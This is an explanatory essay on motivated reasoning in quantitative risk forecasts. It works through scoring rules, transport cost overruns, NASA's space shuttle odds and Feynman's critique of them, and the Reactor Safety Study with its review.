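# Motivated reasoning in quantitative forecasts of technological risk

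## What a motivated risk estimate is and how it could be detected

A quantitative forecast of technological risk is a numerical estimate of the chance that a technology will fail or do harm within a stated time, such as the chance that a dam will burst in the next fifty years or that a laboratory will release a dangerous virus. Engineers, government agencies, academics and campaigners all produce such forecasts, and legislators and investors act on them. The most extreme forecasts concern existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.

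Most people who estimate technological risks care about what follows from their estimates. An agency may want its programme approved, a campaign group may want the same programme stopped, and researchers who study a danger need funding. These interests don't make their estimates wrong, but readers can't tell from a number alone whether its author's wishes have pushed it up or down. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning that favours a conclusion the reasoner wants, usually without the reasoner being aware of it. Forecasts can go wrong in other ways too, so a charge of bias means little unless the accuser says which kind of error is at issue.

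### Five sources of a wrong number

An imaginary engineer reports that a planned dam has a 0.1% chance of failing within fifty years, when the true chance is 1%.

She may have made an honest error because her rock samples happened to come from an unusually sound stretch of the valley. With other samples, she would have erred in the other direction. Over a career, such errors should make some of her estimates too high and others too low.

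Motivated reasoning can lead a forecaster to judge a dam safe because she wants it built. She accepts a reassuring survey at once but sends an alarming one back for a second look, and sincerely believes that she followed the evidence.

She may have privately estimated 1%, known that the ministry would not fund a dam at 1%, and lied by writing down 0.1%. The planning literature calls this strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly stating a false estimate to obtain a decision.

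The slant could also have come from whoever chose which estimate to publish. Suppose the ministry asked ten honest engineers, got answers scattered around 1%, and published the lowest. This is a selection effect, in which what the public hears is slanted by who enters a field or who speaks, even if each person is unbiased.

Finally, she may have had no basis at all. The form had a box for a probability and she put something in it.

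The published number is 0.1% in every version, but the remedies differ. More drilling would correct the bad samples but not the lie. An interviewer might get the liar to confess, because she knows what she did, but this wouldn't work on the engineer who fooled herself, because she doesn't know she did it. The sources of error can also combine. A guess is the easiest kind of number to distort, because no data constrain it.

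### How a wish bends a number without a lie

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that would support the answer they want, and use these to build a case they think would persuade a neutral observer, rather than simply deciding to believe it. Kunda says these people have an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from earlier researchers. They don't realise that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they would have recalled a different part if they had wanted a different answer.

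Evidence limits how far motivated reasoning can shift a belief. In experiments, Kunda and her colleagues led some participants to think well of extraversion and others to think well of introversion. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their descriptions of themselves toward the favoured trait, but the extraverts still described themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. Participants led to favour introversion also recalled more memories of introverted behaviour, and recalled them faster. So people tend to adjust their beliefs rather than reverse them, and they adjust them as far as they can justify. If forecasters behave the same way, their wishes should move an estimate only a little when data are plentiful and much further when the estimate rests on judgement.

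Critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs alone could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning, because people reach flattering conclusions that seem plausible given what they already believe. An engineer who has inspected forty sound dams, for example, will trust a reassuring survey even with no stake in the result. Kunda's answer relied partly on experiments in which people changed their attitudes only when they felt an unease that they could not attribute to another cause, which an explanation based on beliefs alone does not predict. Experimenters can also give people a motive and compare groups, but nobody can do that with a published forecast. Outside the laboratory, motives and prior beliefs occur together, because people who already think a technology is dangerous are the ones who join the campaign against it.

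A consultant's comment on a blog post about scientific conflicts of interest shows what this process feels like from the inside. In the 1990s the consultant worked for a startup that was developing a medical device. The company paid handsomely and provided good dinners and trips to pleasant places, but its people were honest and applied no pressure, and the contract let the consultant publish without showing them the paper first. The job was a cost-effectiveness analysis, which calculates how much benefit a treatment yields for its cost and requires many small choices. The consultant felt perfectly objective at the time, and the work ended on friendly terms. About ten years later, the consultant reread the published article and saw that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device, so that the "base case" was really closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had caught none of this because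 each estimate was reasonable on its own.

Simple multiplication shows how much small shadings can add up to. Analysts often estimate the risk of something that has never happened by breaking it into steps: somebody builds the technology, it spreads, a safeguard fails, nobody notices in time, and so on. They give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply. With six steps at 50% each,

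0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

With 65% at every step, the product is 7.5%, nearly five times as large. An analyst who leans the other way and puts 35% at each step gets about 0.18%. The two results differ by a factor of about forty, yet a reviewer could not call the figure at any single step absurd. The analyst also chooses the number of steps. Adding a seventh step at 65% lowers the 7.5% to 4.9%, and the analyst can present the addition as extra care.

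If errors at the six steps were independent and as likely to go up as down, all six would favour the author's side about one time in sixty-four. A reviewer who compares the choices and finds that they all favour that side therefore has some reason for suspicion. Checking each choice separately would miss this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence when the steps share an assumption, because one honest mistake can then bias them all in the same direction. The reviewer also needs to know what a neutral choice would have been at each step.

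### Calibration and how to score it

Once outcomes are known, a reader can judge forecasts by their results without assessing the reasoning behind them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events over many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them happen.

Two scores turn such a record into a single figure. For the Brier score, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the questions; lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gave a hundred different accidents a 10% chance each, and two of them happened. The two contribute (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 each and the other ninety-eight contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each, so the score is

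(2 × 0.81 + 98 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.026.

If the forecaster had said 2% every time, the score would have been (2 × 0.9604 + 98 × 0.0004) / 100 = 0.0196. The gap between the two scores, 0.0064, is the square of 0.08, the amount by which the forecaster overstated the risk.

A forecaster who gives each of the hundred cases a 2% chance of an accident is calibrated if two accidents occur, but can't tell which cases will have them. Another forecaster who gives four cases 50% and the rest 0% is also calibrated if both accidents are among the four. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.01, which is better than the first's score of about 0.02. The Brier score therefore improves with knowledge of particular cases as well as with calibration.

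The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, again averaged over questions. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. In the accident example, the forecasts of 10% score about −0.149 and the forecasts of 2% about −0.098, the same ranking as before. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If one expert gave an accident a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened, their Brier scores would hardly differ (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores would be −4.6 and −6.9. An expert who had said 0% would score minus infinity. This difference matters a lot for rare disasters, where the dispute is often over whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

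Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it does not occur, the outcome is consistent with 10%, but also with 1% or 40%. Small sets provide little more evidence. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none will occur. A hundred such events provide a much stronger test, because if 10% is right, two or fewer will occur only about one time in five hundred.

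A partial exception is an estimate that is too reassuring, because a single failure can discredit it. If an official puts the chance of failure at one in a hundred thousand and the technology fails on an early attempt, that failure is strong evidence against the estimate. An exaggerated warning takes decades to discredit, if it can be discredited at all. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance this century loses almost no credibility when one year passes without it.

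The best forecasting track records come from short-run questions, because only those resolve soon enough to score. Superforecasters, people whom researchers chose for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, earned the title on such questions.

### The test on 258 transport projects

A bad score shows that a forecaster was wrong, but not whether the error was motivated. To investigate motive, the reader can look for one-sided error, meaning errors that mostly favour the forecaster's own position. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) applied this test to cost estimates for railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Cost estimates are easier to check than probabilities because the actual cost eventually becomes known.

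The study covered 258 projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and completed between 1927 and 1998. For each project, it compared the construction cost that planners forecast when the decision to build was made with the cost recorded in the accounts at completion, adjusting for inflation. If the planners had made only honest errors, overestimates and underestimates should have been about equally common and large.

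In 86% of the projects, the actual cost was higher than the forecast. The average overrun was 28% overall, 20% for roads, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 45% for rail. Underestimates were also larger than overestimates. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found no trend in the size of the errors over the seventy-year period, whether they looked at the 111 projects with a known year of decision or at 246 projects by year of completion.

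Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued from this by elimination. Poor methods and scarce data would produce errors in both directions, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. Sincere optimism might produce a slant, but they thought it incredible that a whole profession would stay sincerely optimistic for seventy years without learning. That left self-interest, since promoters who forecast low costs get their projects started and face little penalty afterwards. They concluded that the best explanation is strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying". One of their examples was the Channel Tunnel, which cost about twice the forecast, although its 1987 prospectus for investors had described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs.

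Flyvbjerg and his co-authors took their direct evidence of intent from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who had interviewed American officials, consultants and planners who worked on transit projects. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its passenger numbers to please a local elected official. Wachs had few cases, though, and called most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote that they did not claim final proof of lying, which fits poorly with their abstract, where they rule out error altogether.

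Flyvbjerg's team could answer some objections. Project promoters complained that early forecasts are rough and that projects change along the way, as when the planners of a Los Angeles light-rail line added safer crossings and better sidewalks. The team replied that decision-makers rely on the forecast available when they decide, and that roughness alone would not push errors mostly in one direction. The team had chosen projects by whether data existed, so the sample was not random. But managers with embarrassing overruns have reason to withhold their accounts, so the true average overrun was probably larger than the sample showed.

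A harder objection came from the transport economists Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They showed that overruns would appear even if no forecast were biased, provided that forecasts influence which projects go ahead. A small example makes the point. Suppose every project ends up costing 100, and honest forecasters say 80, 100 or 120 equally often. A government that builds whatever it expects to cost 100 or less will build the 80s and the 100s and drop the 120s. Half of its projects then overrun by 25%, the rest land on budget, and none comes in cheap. The average overrun is 12.5%, with no liar and no optimist anywhere. (The optimizer's curse, the tendency of forecasters to have overrated whichever item tops a ranking of uncertain estimates, is a close relative.)

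This selection effect weakens the argument from seventy years without learning, because experience does not remove it. It lasts as long as forecasts scatter and governments use them to choose projects. It also complicates a comparison between roads and other projects that seemed to support deception. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors speculated that road forecasts were less slanted because American highway money mostly follows a formula, which leaves promoters less to gain from a low figure. But formula funding also means that fewer projects are chosen by their forecasts, so Eliasson and Fosgerau's mechanism would make road forecasts look better too. Their argument does not settle whether selection alone could produce the figures of 86% and 28%. That depends on how widely the forecasts scattered and how strictly governments chose, which is hard to establish because projects that were never built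 have no final cost to compare with their forecasts.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticised the 2002 conclusions on different grounds. They called "error or lie" a false dichotomy that does not fit how clients procure large infrastructure, and likened the conclusions to fake news. The exchange that followed was bad-tempered and did little to settle the question of intent. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*, complained that they had listed fourteen statistical errors in the critique and that their critics had quietly corrected one and ignored the rest. Even if all fourteen errors are real, they do not show that the planners lied.

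The critics have a point about the dichotomy, and Kunda's work makes it more precise. The 2002 paper defines optimism that follows incentives as deliberate deception. But a planner whose career depends on low forecasts has the kind of directional goal Kunda described, and that goal persists from year to year and across generations of planners. Steady incentives could therefore sustain sincere self-deception for seventy years. The cost data establish that forecasts for approved projects tended to be too low, and by how much, but they are not enough to distinguish deception from wishful thinking, or either from unbiased forecasts that were low by chance and so won the contract.

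### Whether skill with numbers protects

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three co-authors tested whether people who are good with figures are harder to fool, including by themselves. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013), they measured people's numeracy, the ability to understand and use numerical information, and then asked them to interpret the results of a study. Some participants read that the data came from a trial of a skin-rash treatment, while others read that the same data were results on a gun-control ban.

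When the data were labelled as being about gun control, the answers split along political lines and became less accurate. Kahan and colleagues found that the split was wider among the most numerate participants, the opposite of what we would expect if weak reasoning caused the partisan misreading. They explained that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the harder calculation only when the easy reading goes against their side. If the same is true of risk forecasting, a skilled analyst with a stake in the result would bias an estimate more than a less skilled analyst with the same stake.

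The result has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning in general, but not more of it among more numerate people. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Persson and colleagues did not find the effect either, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Pre-registration means publishing the question, the measure of success and the analysis before the result is known, so that researchers cannot choose among analyses afterwards. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to address the complaints about earlier replications, and also found no effect in a large probability sample of Americans, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). However, Kahan's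 own group reported a successful replication in 2017. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophy paper that lists the failed replications, calls the science "hardly settled".

After the failed replications, there is little reason to think that numeracy makes partisans more biased. But the studies found no association, so they don't suggest that it makes partisans less biased either. The participants were members of the public answering one question about politics, not professional risk analysts at work, so the results show at most that forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome still need checking, even when those people are technically skilled.

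Kunda reviewed evidence for a different safeguard, which is to have people expect to justify their judgements to others. People who expected this were less overconfident in their predictions and less prone to anchoring (sticking too close to the first figure they saw) when they estimated probabilities. In some of these studies, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. But some biases persisted despite every appeal to be accurate, and in one experiment people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information.

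### When the motive matters

None of this justifies dismissing an argument because its author wanted the conclusion. If the dam engineer publishes her rock samples and her formula, a rival can redo the calculation, so her hopes no longer matter. Opponents of the dam have hopes too, and rejecting every argument whose author wanted the conclusion would exclude most of the arguments on both sides.

If the engineer instead offers only a figure and her word for it, the reader has to judge the figure by her interest in the dam, her past forecasts and what she stands to lose by being wrong. Most published risk estimates combine inputs that anyone can check with inputs that rest on the author's judgement. A reader can work out how far the judged inputs could have moved the answer. In the six-step calculation, if data fix four of the steps at 50% and the author's opinion supplies the other two, raising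 those two from 50% to 65% raises the result from 1.6% to 2.6%. If all six steps rest on opinion, raising each of them to 65% takes the result to 7.5%.

Knowing a forecaster's motive tells a reader the likely direction of the error but not its size. A reader who learns that a rail promoter wants a line approved can expect the cost forecast to be too low, but can't tell by how much. Estimating the correction requires a reference class, the set of past events from which a forecaster estimates a probability or, here, an overrun. In the 58 finished rail projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied, costs exceeded forecasts by 45% on average, though with a wide spread. A treasury official can add that 45% to the cost forecast for the next approved line without deciding whether its planners lied, fooled themselves or simply made the lowest of several honest forecasts. Someone forecasting a catastrophe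 that has never happened has no such set of past cases to use.

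## Official odds for the space shuttle and for nuclear reactors

In the 1970s and 1980s, two American agencies gave odds of disaster for technologies they were promoting. Managers at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. A study sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Accidents followed in both cases. Reviewers also examined the reasoning behind each estimate, so readers can judge how the agencies arrived at their odds as well as how accurate the odds were.

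### Where the shuttle figures came from

The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

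A count of past rocket flights supported the engineers. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer (the official who protects people on the ground from stray rockets), found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He wrote that with special care over parts and inspection, builders might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle carried two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

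NASA officials replied that Ullian had counted unmanned rockets. A NASA safety analysis of February 1985, prepared for missions that would carry a plutonium power supply, stated that because the shuttle carried people "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The analysis also stated that crewed programmes had a history of success and relied on engineering judgement rather than numerical probabilities. Feynman objected that NASA cited this history but refused to use it to calculate a probability. He also asked why, if NASA was relying on judgement instead, the managers' judgement differed so enormously from that of their engineers. His appendix contains no calculation that leads to 1 in 100,000.

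Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines and worked out his own from test data. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that running time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess amounts to at least one surprise in 500 uses of an engine.

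| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting unforeseen problems only | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The lowest estimates came from the people who had sold the engines and the people who were selling the programme. But there are only five estimates, and the Marshall engineers don't fit the pattern well, since they worked for NASA and gave a figure over 300 times higher than that of the managers they reported to. Nor can the differences be explained simply by engineers being candid and managers not, because Rocketdyne's low estimate came from engineers.

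Feynman's account of the flight reviews shows how officials reassured themselves in small steps. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and after some flights engineers found that hot gas had eroded them. The designers had expected no erosion. In one experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one radius, and the erosion had reached a third of that, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which an engineer would call a failed design.

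The rules for the engines' turbine blades loosened in a similar way. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. By 1986, NASA allowed blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds (converted to full power), the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack. When someone objected that this removed the twofold margin, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that is 1,900 seconds, which is above the limit. Two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Citing only the turbine without cracks fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, and Feynman thought that the people doing it had fooled themselves.

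### Two losses in 135 flights

The shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two of them with their crews, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If every flight had the same chance p of ending in a loss, the chance of two or more losses was

1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134.

The chance of two or more losses is about one in a million with the managers' p of 0.00001 and 39% with the engineers' 0.01. NASA's official figure is a little uncertain. Bryan O'Connor, who later directed shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. Even with that estimate, the chance of two or more losses would have been only about 1 in 11,000.

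Over the 135 flights, the managers' and engineers' forecasts look about equally good by Brier score (0.0148 and 0.0146), but the engineers' forecast has a better logarithmic score, at −0.078 compared with −0.171 for the managers'. The best possible logarithmic score for any fixed forecast is −0.077.

The shuttle's flight record is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, but only weak evidence for the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at the 95% level, with a constant risk anywhere between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. According to the Los Angeles Times, a contractor's study for NASA just after Challenger estimated the risk at 1 in 78, which fits the record as well as 1 in 100 does.

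The risk wasn't constant, though, because NASA kept changing the shuttle. Near the end of the programme, a study by NASA analysts, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, combined the latest risk model with lessons from thirty years of flying to calculate the risk at milestones beginning with the first launch. According to the space-history news site collectSPACE, the study put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger.

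If those figures are right, the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten, and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand. At such odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. It may have been lucky, or the later estimates may be somewhat too high. The analysts who made them knew about both accidents and could put a probability on weaknesses that nobody had measured in 1981.

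### The case for NASA

Feynman offered two explanations of the managers' figure and didn't choose between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, which would be strategic misrepresentation. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which he thought would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers.

The second explanation, poor communication, partly excuses the managers. A manager who never hears the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 isn't lying when he reports 1 in 100,000. But the managers had reason to doubt their figure even without hearing the engineers', because the flight reviews recorded the eroded seals and officials discussed the erosion before approving Challenger's launch. Poor communication may explain why the managers didn't know the engineers' odds, but it doesn't explain why they found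 the erosion reassuring when it was a warning.

Another defence is that the method of assessment could have produced the error without any motive. Cross and Vesely, a NASA engineer and a retired colleague, note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have generally failed more often on early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. Analysts usually model a mature vehicle, one whose early faults testing and flying have already removed. This could account for much of the gap between the engineers' 1 in 100 and the later estimate of 1 in 10, but not for the further factor of a thousand between engineers and managers, because the managers weren't relying on a formal assessment of a mature vehicle.

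NASA could have made more use of such assessments. In a history of risk analysis at the agency, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report that early assessments gave missions only a small probability of success, and that NASA's use of the method grew significantly after Challenger. Early risk models were crude, and NASA could have had good technical reasons to distrust them. But if its leaders distrusted the method because they disliked the results, they were holding bad news to a stricter standard than good news.

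NASA's record is better on the main engines, which caused neither loss. If the consultant's upper figure of 2 in 100 had been correct for every mission, the chance of flying 135 missions without an engine-caused loss would have been about 7%. The Marshall engineers' 1 in 300 gives 64%, and management's 1 in 100,000 gives nearly 100%. The absence of engine disasters is therefore somewhat strong evidence against the highest estimate, but hardly any evidence against the others.

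### How the Reactor Safety Study built its number

The AEC had a motive similar to NASA's, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, has openly acknowledged. The NRC's history post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) traces the study's origins and later troubles to the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. AEC officials hoped to persuade people that accidents were very improbable, but before the late 1960s engineers had neither usable data nor an accepted method for estimating the odds. A 1957 government study had estimated how bad an accident could be but did not try to estimate how likely one was. In 1972 the AEC's chairman told Congress that a new study would also inform the agency's recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents.

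The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but worried about whether they dared to carry it out. The project took three years, about four million dollars and sixty people, roughly ten of them AEC employees. The NRC published the result, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

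No commercial reactor of the kinds in the study had melted its core in about 200 reactor-years of operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The team therefore had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree gives the probability for a branch by working backward from the failed system to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause the failure.

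An invented example shows how the two fit together. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000. This path, a burst pipe followed by the failure of both pumps, then melts the core once in ten million reactor-years. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of paths and combined the probabilities of those that led to a melted core.

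Much depends on whether the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten is what engineers call a common cause failure, in which a single event, such as a fire that burns through both pumps' cables, stops both at once. Both pumps then fail about one time in 1,000, and this path to a melted core is about ten times as likely. In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

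The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction (about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). For the hundred reactors the team expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core melt at one of them. The team estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant.

### What the Lewis review found

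Critics attacked the study at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published a full-length challenge, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 1977. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly about the study's executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had been neither.

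Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study "a conscientious and honest effort" and judged its basic method sound. They couldn't tell whether its estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty range was too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much.

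Their clearest example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail together in one type of reactor. One rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the three failed independently, all would fail one time in a trillion, and the team used this as its lower bound. For an upper bound, it supposed that one failure in a hundred takes out all three rods, which gives one in a million. The team then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root:

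√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing justified treating the two bounds as equally far from the truth. An ordinary average of the two bounds gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Anyone who wanted a small estimate could have got one by choosing a low enough lower bound.

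Lewis and colleagues found several other reasons to distrust the stated range. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. In one of the two, an automatic pump shutoff cut the calculated chance of a melt after one kind of fault by a factor of ten, but many of the other 98 had no such shutoff. The reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. On one part of the work, they credited the team with honest effort but thought its members represented too narrow a range of scientific opinion. This selection effect also narrowed the stated uncertainty.

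However, other errors exaggerated the danger. The study made almost no allowance for operators improvising in an emergency, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The team also "smoothed" its results by adding a tenth of the probability of neighbouring categories of radioactive release to the probability of each category, which artificially raised the total risk. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk. Critics who had an interest in a high estimate were evidently not looking for errors that raised it.

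The body of the study doesn't show the one-sided error that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in transport costs. The reviewers found mistakes in both directions but couldn't determine their net effect. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. He believed that Rasmussen agreed.

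*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which defends earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's results were most likely quite pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The institute does research for electricity companies, so it had its own interest in the answer, but the claim is specific enough for a critic to check.

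### The executive summary and its withdrawal

The slant is much easier to see in the executive summary, which is all that most of the public and most policymakers read. Its charts compared the risk from a hundred reactors with the risks from plane crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteorites. According to the summary, a reactor accident killing a thousand people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many in an American population centre, at one chance in a million per year.

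Those charts included only deaths soon after an accident. A footnote disclosed this and explained that comparable long-term figures did not exist for the other hazards. But the summary's tables show how much this left out. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the team expected 170 extra cancers a year. Most would occur over a few decades, so the total could reach several thousand. At about the same likelihood, the team expected fewer than ten early deaths.

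The authors also extrapolated selectively in the summary. One heading was about the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if the country had a thousand reactors. Multiplying the study's figure by a thousand gives 1 in 20 per year. The authors told readers not to do this, because future reactors would probably be safer. That argument was reasonable, but they had applied results from two reactors to a hundred when the outcome was reassuring.

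Lewis and colleagues called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and said it understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the odds. Lewis told the NRC that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, not a summary. The summary did give the uncertainty factors in notes beneath its charts, and it said that society should judge what level of risk was acceptable. The NRC's 1975 press release had fewer qualifications and called the study "soundly based and impressive".

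In its policy statement of January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the criticisms. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and said that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data, and it supported wider use of the method in regulation. Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

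### Comparing the estimate with melted cores

The American operating record can't show whether Rasmussen's central estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year, was right or wrong. Three Mile Island seemed to refute it because the melt came so early. When Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978, the largest American commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, and the estimate implied about a 1.5% chance of a melt in that time. But stopping the count just after an accident always makes the record look bad. Roughly a hundred American reactors running for forty years make about 4,000 reactor-years, in which one core melted. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 18% at the study's central figure and 63% at 1 in 4,000, the upper end of its range. One melt in 4,000 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between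 about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 700.

The worldwide record is larger, but the result depends on what one counts. By the mid-2020s, power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, one would expect about one core melt. Five cores melted in the best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. If all five melts were independent, the chance of five or more at that rate would be about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

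But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of cores leaves three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design the study did not cover. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 26%, or a little less because the operating years of Soviet-type reactors should also be subtracted from the total. A critic and a defender of nuclear power could each pick an honest-looking count from this range. The study's figure was also for American plants, and the odds may have been quite different for a plant behind a low sea wall in Japan.

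The tsunami at Fukushima, which knocked out several backups at once, supports one of the reviewers' complaints. The study's logic depended on backups failing separately, but Lewis and colleagues had listed "floods, tsunamis" among the events most likely to defeat multiple safety systems together.

The accident at Three Mile Island helped the study's reputation, and the NRC's history post says it rescued the study. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a good deal to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. The accident began with a routine disturbance, became a small leak when a valve stuck open, and got worse when operators cut back the emergency cooling. A single accident can support a ranking of dangers even when it provides almost no evidence about whether the overall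 rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

### A number that reviewers could take apart

Reviewers had found fault with the reactor estimate before Three Mile Island, and Ullian's count of rocket failures didn't depend on Challenger. A reader could therefore have had good reason to doubt either official number before the accidents, though finding that reason took different work in each case.

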